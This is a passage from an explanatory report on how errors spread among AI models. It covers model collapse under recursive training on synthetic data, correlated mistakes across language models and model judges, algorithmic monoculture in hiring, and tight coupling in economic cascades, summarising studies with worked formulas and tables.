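Cloudflare's machines recovered once they loaded a good file, but a trained model doesn't reread its training data, so correcting the data doesn't fix the model. One flawed dataset or teacher can affect every model derived from it, and each of those models needs its own retraining or workaround. This is one reason separately built models may share an error. As with other undeclared consumers, the owner of the dataset or teacher may not know these models exist. If another company had already distilled a student from GPT-5.5, the instruction in Codex wouldn't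 affect that student.

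## When does training on model output degrade later models?

Repeated training on model output can degrade later models even when every output looks plausible. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines this process, called *model collapse*, as one generation's output polluting the training data of the next. Models first lose information about rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

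Model collapse differs from inheriting one false fact, such as the nonsense phrase about electron microscopy, because there is no single wrong item to find and delete. Each generation trains on a finite sample of the previous one's output, so it misses some rare cases by chance. The model may also be too simple to fit the data, or the training method may fit it badly. These small errors accumulate, so collapse is closer to compounding than to a cascade. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, add that collapse needs no attacker, unlike data poisoning, and that it develops over several generations, whereas distillation can pass on a trait in one. A rare nonsense phrase would probably be among the first things lost in a collapse, along with many rarely mentioned facts.

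### Refitting a normal distribution

The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, as the model. Each new model is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of 100 numbers drawn from the previous one.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It comes out slightly too low when calculated from a sample, because the sample's own mean is closer to the numbers than the true mean is. With n numbers, the shortfall averages 1/n, so after t generations the expected variance is

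E[σ²(t)] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ²(0)

With 100 numbers, it shrinks by 1% a generation. After 100 generations, 0.99¹⁰⁰ of it is left, or about 37%.

Statisticians usually correct the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but this doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, use the corrected formula and find that the variance in any single run still tends to zero, even though the expected variance stays constant. This happens because the changes multiply, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves only 99%. After 100 generations, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left, compared with about 13% without the correction, while a few runs with very high variance keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages can hide collapse, because developers train only a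 few sequences of models.

The variance shrinks very slowly if the samples are large. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value. Rare items can disappear much sooner. Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that records only how often each word occurs. A word that appears once in the original text has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next generation's text, and a word that is lost can never return. If a word appears λ times, its chance of surviving k generations is at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). Over ten generations, this bound guarantees a survival chance of more than 99.99% for a word that appears 100 times, but only 39% for one that appears five times.

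### Replacing the data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues showed this degradation in Meta's small language model OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation for every passage, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real text cut perplexity from 115 to 34, but later generations lost part of this gain. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

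When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly. The comparison is slightly confounded because they also trained those models for ten passes through the data instead of five. Generating the text with beam search probably also made the collapse worse, because beam search looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual ones, even when the model has learned them.

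In this experiment, new synthetic data replaced most or all of the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep the old data and add to it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, performance on held-out stories got worse with each generation. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, it stayed the same or improved. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic.)

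Accumulated datasets are also larger, which could explain the improvement, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with increasingly large sets of new ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why keeping the old data matters. Let c be the expected squared error of the first model. If each model trains only on data from the previous one, every generation adds another c, so after n generations the error is nc. If the data accumulates, generation i's new noise affects only 1/i of the training set. Its contribution to the squared error is therefore c/i², and the total is

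c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < cπ²/6

The error can never exceed about 1.64 times that of the first model. The table gives the error as a multiple of c, with values calculated from these formulas:

| Generation | Replace with the same amount | Replace with a growing amount | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, yet the error has hardly changed since generation 10. But the synthetic data doesn't help either. A model trained only on the original data would have an error of 1, while one trained on ten times as much real data would have an error of 0.1.

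Accumulation also worked less well for one type of image model. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of these models on photographs of faces, the error kept rising even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The later images still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

### Can a small share of synthetic data cause collapse?

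*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict the reassuring result about accumulation. It proves that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. It also finds that larger models generally degrade more if the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from N observations with a variance of 1, and a share p of them comes from a source whose average is wrong by b. The expected squared error is then roughly

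1/N + p²b²

More data reduces the first term but not the second. If 1% of the observations are wrong by 0.5 on average, the second term is 0.000025, which is as large as the first term at 40,000 observations. Beyond that point, collecting more of the same mixture reduces the error less and less. This is a serious limitation for a developer who expects to keep gaining from more data, but the error doesn't grow from one generation to the next.

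Researchers use "collapse" for both problems and for several others. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some definitions count any rise in average error as collapse, while others require the rise to be catastrophic or unlimited. Others concern the loss of variety, the loss of rare cases or the appearance of things that never occurred in the real data. Another concerns how much a model gains from extra data.

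These differences have led researchers to opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment, an image generator's error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited a levelling-off in the same work as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, a clear loss that still leaves the model far from useless.

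Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on developers deleting all their old data, which they don't do. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer had also worked on the accumulation study, so was not a neutral judge, but the criticism of the deletion assumption seems right. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

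Image models trained on model output can lose the ability to produce new images, a failure that neither variance nor average error describes well. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained a series of image generators, each only on the previous one's output. The early models produced new images, but after several generations the models could only copy their training images. Those images had gathered into tight clusters, which made them easier to memorise. Choosing a more varied subset for training slowed the shift towards copying.

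### Which models collapse when they learn from one another?

Most of this research studies one model that learns from its own output. In practice, a model may learn from a competitor's text on the web, or from a teacher that later trains on its students' output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, work out which models collapse in a network where models learn from each other.

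They draw an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. A source with no incoming arrows is *stable*. It can be real data, or a model that trained once on real data and never changes. Call a learning model *cut off* if no path of arrows leads to it from any stable source. The condition is then:

A learning model collapses if and only if it is cut off or a path leads to it from a model that is cut off.

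Wu and colleagues say that a model collapses if its error, divided by the error it would have had with the same number of real examples, grows without limit over repeated rounds of training. Their six-model example shows how the condition works:

| Model | Trains on output from | Collapses? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (stable source) | No |
| 2 | None (stable source) | No |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | No |
| 4 | Itself | Yes |
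| 5 | 2 and 4 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | No |

Model 4 is cut off because it trains only on its own output. Each round adds new estimation errors and nothing corrects them, so the model drifts further from the truth. Model 5 isn't cut off, since it also trains on model 2's output, but it still drifts with model 4. If half of its data comes from model 4, it takes on about half of that model's drift, so its squared error grows about a quarter as fast, but still without limit.

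Model 6 trains only on synthetic data but doesn't collapse. All of that data comes from model 3, which trains on stable sources, so its errors stay bounded. The original source of a model's training data therefore matters more than whether the data is synthetic.

Adding a single training link can make every model in a network collapse. In another example, model 1 is a fixed teacher, and models 2 to 5 learn from it and from one another. Model 3 also trains on real data, and no model collapses. But if model 1 starts to train on model 2's output, these two models learn only from each other, and all five collapse. Model 3 collapses despite its real data because it still learns from models 1 and 2.

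Wu and colleagues simulated both versions for 50 rounds, with 1,000 examples passing along each arrow. They used linear regression, logistic regression (which predicts yes-or-no outcomes) and a harder curved model. In the original network, no model's error exceeded five times that of a model trained on real data. With the extra arrow, the errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and the largest was more than 80 times that of a model trained on real data. They also trained image generators on handwritten digits and small photographs. Their theory doesn't cover these models, but image quality still stabilised in the original network and got steadily worse with the extra arrow.

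The proofs assume that all the models are trained to learn the same thing, that every arrow supplies at least a fixed share of the data in every round, that each round brings new random errors, and that the amount of data per round doesn't grow too quickly. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) shows in similar simple models that fast enough growth can prevent collapse. For example, if the amount of data doubles every generation, each generation adds about half as much error as the last, so the total stays below twice the first generation's error.

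The condition seems too pessimistic for the web because it assumes that a model's output remains a fixed share of other models' training data, however bad that output becomes. Under this assumption, one cut-off model whose output reaches the web would eventually ruin every model that trains on web text. In practice, people would probably stop using the model, and developers would filter out much of its text. The more hopeful half of the result, that a model can safely learn from synthetic data with good origins, doesn't depend on anyone continuing to use a ruined model.

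A stable training process can still produce models that are wrong. If a fixed teacher model has learned something false, it can pass the error to every student in every round without any of them collapsing, because the error never grows. A developer can use the condition to tell whether errors will keep growing, but not how large they already are.

### How much does fresh real data help?

Adding new real data in every generation weakens old errors as well as diluting new ones. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied the type of model behind many image generators. If a share α of each generation's training data is fresh and real, only 1 − α of it carries over the previous model's errors. The contribution of an error made m generations ago therefore shrinks by a factor of

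(1 − α)²ᵐ

The exponent is doubled because errors are measured by their squares. The table applies this formula to three shares. The last column adds up the errors from infinitely many generations, assuming that each generation introduces a new error of the same size.

| Fresh real data | Left of an error after five generations | Total, as a multiple of one generation's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 5.3 |
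| 50% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 90% | Almost none | 1.0 |

The theory gives only rough totals because it holds only up to constant factors and only when each generation's own error is small. In a 20-generation test with artificial data, the output spread out badly with 10% fresh data, kept its structure but blurred somewhat with 50%, and stayed stable with 90%.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) similarly proves that repeated training stays within a fixed distance of the truth if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold. Neither result gives a safe percentage for a large language model. The right share depends on how much error each generation adds and how much the developer can accept.

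Even plenty of fresh data doesn't eliminate the degradation. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies a cause of collapse that would remain even if the models learned perfectly. Diffusion models generate an image by gradually removing noise, and developers stop the process slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable. This leaves a little blur in the image, which the next model learns and adds to.

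With some fresh data in every generation, this process settles at a mixture of the real data blurred once, twice, three times and so on. According to the paper's formula, the average number of blurrings is 1/α, where α is the share of fresh data, so it is two with 50% fresh data and ten with 10%. Blurring removes fine structure much faster than coarse structure, so a test of average quality could miss much of the damage, as with rare words.

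### Why have the best models kept improving?

Developers of the leading models use a great deal of synthetic data, and their models were still improving quickly in 2026, so substantial use of model output doesn't necessarily make new models worse soon. Synthetic data may still have left these models worse than they would have been with more human text, but outsiders have no such versions to compare them with. A model can also get better at most things while losing rare knowledge that few benchmarks test.

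Part of the explanation is that developers keep their old data and add new human data, so they avoid the training conditions that cause the most dramatic collapse in experiments. Also, only a few generations of models have been trained since synthetic text became common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on models that act as agents, still warns that repeated training on purely synthetic data brings diminishing and eventually negative returns, and that relying on only a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile.

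Selecting which outputs to train on is probably just as important. The theories described so far assume that the next model trains on whatever the last one produced. A developer can instead generate many answers and keep only those that pass a check, such as running a program or testing a proof. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the check passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 66.5% of all answers are right and pass, while 3% are wrong and pass, so about 96% of the kept answers are right. The next model can therefore learn from better answers than the last one usually gave.

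*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data was much better for training than unverified data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset. This is possible because the check adds information that the model didn't have. For example, whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what the model predicted. Such a check works rather like a stable source in the graph condition, although the theorem doesn't cover it. If the checker is another model that trains on the same output, it may drift along with the other models.

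Checking answers can also remove rare cases. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right and 10% of hard ones, and the developer gives it equal numbers of each. Even with a perfect check, hard problems make up only 10% of the answers that pass, down from half of the original problems. If nobody corrects for this, the next model gets less practice on the hard problems, where it needs it most. Generating more attempts at those problems would help but require more computation. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes a related problem, in which developers who each select data using only what they can see locally introduce biases of their own.

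Verification works best where answers are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. It is much harder for history, medical advice or descriptions of obscure places, where a plausible error may look just like a fact. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known ways to prevent collapse require a developer to control the training loop, know which model produced the data or have labels for it. A developer who trains on text from the web may have none of these. Shumailov and colleagues expect companies that have web collections from before AI text became common to have an advantage.

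Learning from other companies' models isn't always harmful. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work on linear regression in which every model learned from all the others. That work suggested this could make the models more accurate, but also more alike.

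## Why do different models make the same mistake?

Two models can make the same mistake even if neither has read the other's output. Suppose the manufacturer with the misread bar chart had also asked a second company's model to read it. If the chart had misled both models in the same way, both would have reported 105,000 units, and the match would have looked like confirmation.

Errors are *correlated* when different systems make them on the same cases more often than they would if the errors were independent. Models may share a blind spot because they learned from much of the same text, or they may fail together because a question is hard or misleading. They can also fail together for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes research in which the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that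 companies with several AI providers may still face simultaneous failures because the providers share infrastructure and data.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm with 71 models and Hugging Face's with 349, and had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied error amplification among agents.)

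When two models both got a question on the Helm leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. These figures include only questions that both models got wrong, because counting shared correct answers would make any two good models look alike.

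An older Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A customer who compared the two models' answers to find mistakes would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers' regression for Helm implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds only about five percentage points.

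Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models' errors converge as the models improve. They partly acknowledge a less worrying explanation. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may fall mostly on questions where one wrong option is nearly correct. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect.

### What shared errors do to a check

Developers often use one model to grade another. In the simplest version, which Kim and colleagues tested, the judge marks an answer as right if it matches the judge's own. The judge then overrates the other model by

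P(both wrong, same answer) − P(judge wrong, other model right)

Suppose the judge gets 90% of four-option questions right and the model it grades gets 60%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, so the judge would accept wrong answers on about 1.3% of the questions. It would also reject right answers on 6%, and so underrate the model by about 4.7 points. Now suppose the model gets every question wrong that the judge gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions. The judge then accepts wrong answers on 6% of all the questions and never rejects a right one, so it overrates the model by 6 points.

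On Helm, the judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. They underrated more accurate models, because they couldn't recognise a right answer to a question they had got wrong. A developer who relies on such a judge will therefore underestimate the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

A checker may only need to accept or reject a claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of false claims that both accept:

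p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 20% of false claims, independent errors would let 4% get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% get past.

Choosing a checker from a different model family may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

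The formula shows why the benefit is small. In the example with two 20% error rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving the checker's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them to 6.3%. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. These models judged fixed claims, and the researchers warn that a model checking another model's writing may share more of its errors.

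### How many opinions are ten models worth?

If N models have errors of the same size and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times that of one model. For independent models it would be 1/N. The group is therefore worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. Ten copies of one model with a correlation of 0.68 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10/7.12, or about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here. For yes-or-no answers, the formula is only a rough guide to how well a group will do.

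The figure of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which tested four small open models several times on questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. It is the average correlation between runs of the same model, which ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The average correlation between different models was 0.40. At that level, ten different models would be worth about 2.2 independent ones.

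The researchers also had copies of Llama bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market, where the bets set a price that serves as the group's forecast. Ten copies reached 67.6% accuracy, while a single copy reached 70.2%. In a separate test of group size, accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models rate highly. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. But correlation between copies largely measures consistency. A model that always gives the same answer has a correlation of 1 with itself, however good its answers are. The experiment therefore shows that preference training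 makes extra copies less useful, but it doesn't show that the training makes different companies' models more alike.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the probabilities that three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave for events in 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

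Much of this correlation may come from the events themselves. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and all forecasters share the same outcome. If two people forecast pure toss-ups, each privately flipping a coin to decide whether to say 40% or 60%, their errors have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts are unrelated, because each outcome shifts both errors by the same amount. The human range comes from other research, so it may not be comparable either.

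The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and were much less accurate than the site's human forecasters. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to the forecasters after ChatGPT's launch and found none, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

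*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) found even closer agreement in live buy-or-sell calls on 24 large American stocks between February and November 2026. The system queried Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, all three calls were "buy" 97% of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96.

Models that always recommend "buy" will be right or wrong together, so the correlation adds little to the observation that all three made optimistic calls. The sample also overstates how often they agreed. Of all DeepSeek's calls, 27.5% were "sell", but the comparison excluded most of those because at least one of the other models had made no call.

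Three other studies measured correlation on more ordinary tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) compared seven older models on multiple-choice questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on making rough estimates of unknown quantities.

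| Study | Answers combined | Error correlation | Worth in independent opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one small model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | 9 from different models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Nee and colleagues | 7 from different models | 0.29 | 2.6 |
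| Spiro | 3 from different models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Zhang | 3 from different models | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the models. The two highest correlations between different models come from forecasts and stock calls, where an unexpected outcome pushes every model's error in the same direction.

### Is the problem in the models or in the questions?

The main objection to these findings is that question difficulty alone can produce correlated errors. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones wrong. Each model is wrong on 40% of the questions overall, so a baseline that multiplies the two error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 16%. Both will in fact be wrong on 25%, which gives a correlation of 0.375, close to the 0.39 between Kohli's judges.

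Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. But their baseline assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option. If one of three wrong options draws 75% of the errors and the other two split the rest evenly, unrelated models will give the same wrong answer 59% of the time, almost exactly the average on HELM.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data from both leaderboards. Garg had also worked on the original study. The reanalysis used a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item. It treated every answer option as a separate item, so the difficulty estimates also reflected how tempting each wrong option was. After this adjustment, the excess correlation fell sharply, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive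 to slightly negative. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) found a similar result with 27,842 questions. Median agreement between models was 0.498 after a correction for chance, but the correlation left after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018.

This adjustment can also hide a real problem, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same myth, a question about that myth will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 random forests, a simpler type of prediction model, all trained on the same income data. The forests seemed almost uncorrelated until the researchers added other types of model that failed on different cases. The same happened with OpenAI's models on Helm.

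A sufficiently flexible baseline can provably explain away any pattern of shared errors. In the extreme case, the baseline assumes that each question has a hidden property that determines which models get it wrong. No shared errors are then left to count as correlation. An analyst therefore has to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal, and can't make that decision from the data.

Jo and colleagues conclude that the Helm data can't show whether its models share errors beyond what difficulty explains. The Hugging Face data is clearer, because its models fall into two groups that match their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects. This suggests that some of the similarity comes from how the models were built.

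Two other findings hold up fairly well because they rely on more than the models' overall error rates. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about it. The majority vote of nine judges was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points below the prediction for independent judges, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap. Dividing the items more finely raised this share to 13.5%. Some items may be easy for people but hard for every model, but those items are arguably examples of a shared blind spot.

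*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. The researchers compared how 38 models responded to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing pairs of responses together, since texts with similar structure compress better. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. For each question, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers would match, so that two models choosing the same tempting option would not count as evidence of similarity. The pattern held on all ten benchmarks, even after adjustments for accuracy and for the meaning of what the models wrote, though the average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Question difficulty alone can't easily explain this, because it should affect equally accurate pairs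 in much the same way.

The evidence that models from the same developer share more errors is weaker. Kim and colleagues found that they do, but in Zinner's data, the groups of models that failed together hardly matched the groups made by the same developer. In the study of rough estimates, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Buying models from two companies is therefore a poor guarantee that their errors will be independent.

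The results on judges and checkers don't depend on the baseline, because they count wrong answers that got through. A false claim does the same damage whether two models accepted it because it was hard to assess or because they had learned the same myth. But the remedy depends on the cause. A model trained on different text might not have learned the myth, but it probably wouldn't help with an illegible chart.

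### Do the newest models still fail together?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that different models do make the same mistakes, but don't settle why. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% to 2.6% of the problems. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on so few problems.

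The correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to work out how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each fail on half the questions, with no correlation between any two of them. In one case, either all three fail on a question or exactly one does, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely, so all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. In another case, either none fail or exactly two do, again with four equally likely outcomes, so all three never fail together. A team that tested its models two at a time would get the same results in both cases.

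The format of the questions also affects how often models fail together. When Chen had models write their own answers to graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from a list, all of them failed on the same 12.7% of questions, a higher rate than with multiple choice. One reason may be that at least one model in a large group is likely to guess the right option from a list. Agents seldom give each other multiple-choice questions, so leaderboards that use them may underestimate how often all the models would fail at real work.

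*FinGREAT* (2026), a financial benchmark from October, compares an even newer pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were equally accurate at classifying 483 passages. At least one of them was wrong on 43 passages, and both were wrong on 27, so each made 35 errors. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only two or three passages. The correlation between their errors works out at about 0.75, and comparing their answers would have exposed just 8 of each model's 35 mistakes.

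Some of the 27 passages may have been ambiguous, and the benchmark's results don't show the cause. There were only two passages that all 44 models got wrong, so for nearly every mistake, some model had the right answer, but it is hard to know which model to trust.

### When many employers use the same model

When many decision-makers rely on the same model, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan developed the theory in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each decision-maker and still produce worse results overall than separate, noisier judgements (*Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026).

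A simple example shows how. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, and one applicant is outstanding. A firm's own interviews identify this person 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's. An algorithm does so 80% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking, so if it misses the person, both firms do. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant:

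| | Other firm interviews | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm interviews | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each has a 40% chance, compared with 42% if both had relied on interviews. Both firms end up slightly worse off with the more accurate method because neither can benefit from noticing what the other missed.

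Kim and colleagues tested related ideas with real résumés in a hiring simulation. Each firm used a language model to rank 60 applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none.

Some of the excluded 20% were probably poor candidates, and the exclusion rate doesn't distinguish them from good candidates whom every model underrated. Even twenty perfectly accurate firms would all have chosen the same top quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75%.

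Peng and Garg also argued in 2024 that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. Firms have jobs to fill, so if several want the same person, that person picks one and the other firms move down their lists. About as many people get jobs as when firms use different models, but those with offers have more choice. Kim and colleagues tested this with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job. Hired applicants got jobs at firms they liked better when every firm used the same model, and did worst when firms ranked applicants at random.

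A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one with random rankings, but only about twice as likely with a shared model. The smaller advantage helps people who don't have time to send dozens of applications.

As the theory predicts, firms did worse when they all shared a single model. They were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest than firms in any other market that used language models. However, firms did best when each used one of five recent models from five different companies. Those models shared more errors than a random selection would have, but in this simulation their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

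Although applicants benefit on average, their outcomes differ widely. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that, in Peng and Garg's theory, monoculture makes outcomes especially variable for high-risk individuals. If the shared model underrates a good candidate, every firm gives that candidate the same low ranking, and applying to more firms does little to help.

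## When could a cascade do economy-wide harm?

An error does economy-wide harm when it damages many organisations that had no dealings with the one that made it. To do that, it has to spread faster than people can find it, stop it and undo its effects. This is more likely when systems act on outputs quickly and automatically, many organisations depend on one source, their actions are hard to reverse, and nobody can see the whole chain.

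The effects of these conditions multiply. Suppose a data service publishes a wrong exchange rate, and 1,000 companies each use it to make 20 automatic payments an hour, losing $50 on each. Together they lose $1 million an hour. If somebody stops the payments after half an hour and the companies recover 90% of the money, the loss is $50,000. If it takes three days to trace the problem and no money comes back, the loss is $72 million, or 1,440 times as much. One strong safeguard can therefore make up for several weak ones. If companies can reverse every payment, for example, slow detection matters much less.

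### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow described a similar danger in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a *tightly coupled* system, such as a nuclear reactor, each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes if something goes wrong. A university is loosely coupled, because if one department gets its timetable wrong, the others can usually wait or work around it.

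Perrow thought the worst systems were both tightly coupled and complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the operators can't foresee. He called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought they would happen sooner or later, however careful the staff were. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity too. The CrowdStrike sensor, for example, crashed the computers it was installed to protect.

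Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control objected that well-trained organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents. It is hard to say who is right, because Perrow never specified how often an accident must occur to count as normal. But the idea of slack is useful either way. A person who reads a forecast before ordering steel adds slack by being slow, and an agent that places the order in seconds removes it. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average, so ten minutes' slack could have saved it about $100 million.

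### Why connected networks can fail suddenly

Two networks that depend on each other can collapse abruptly even if each would lose capacity gradually on its own. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues proved this for a simple model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature*, 2010). Their example is a power grid whose stations need instructions from a communications network, which in turn needs electricity from the stations.

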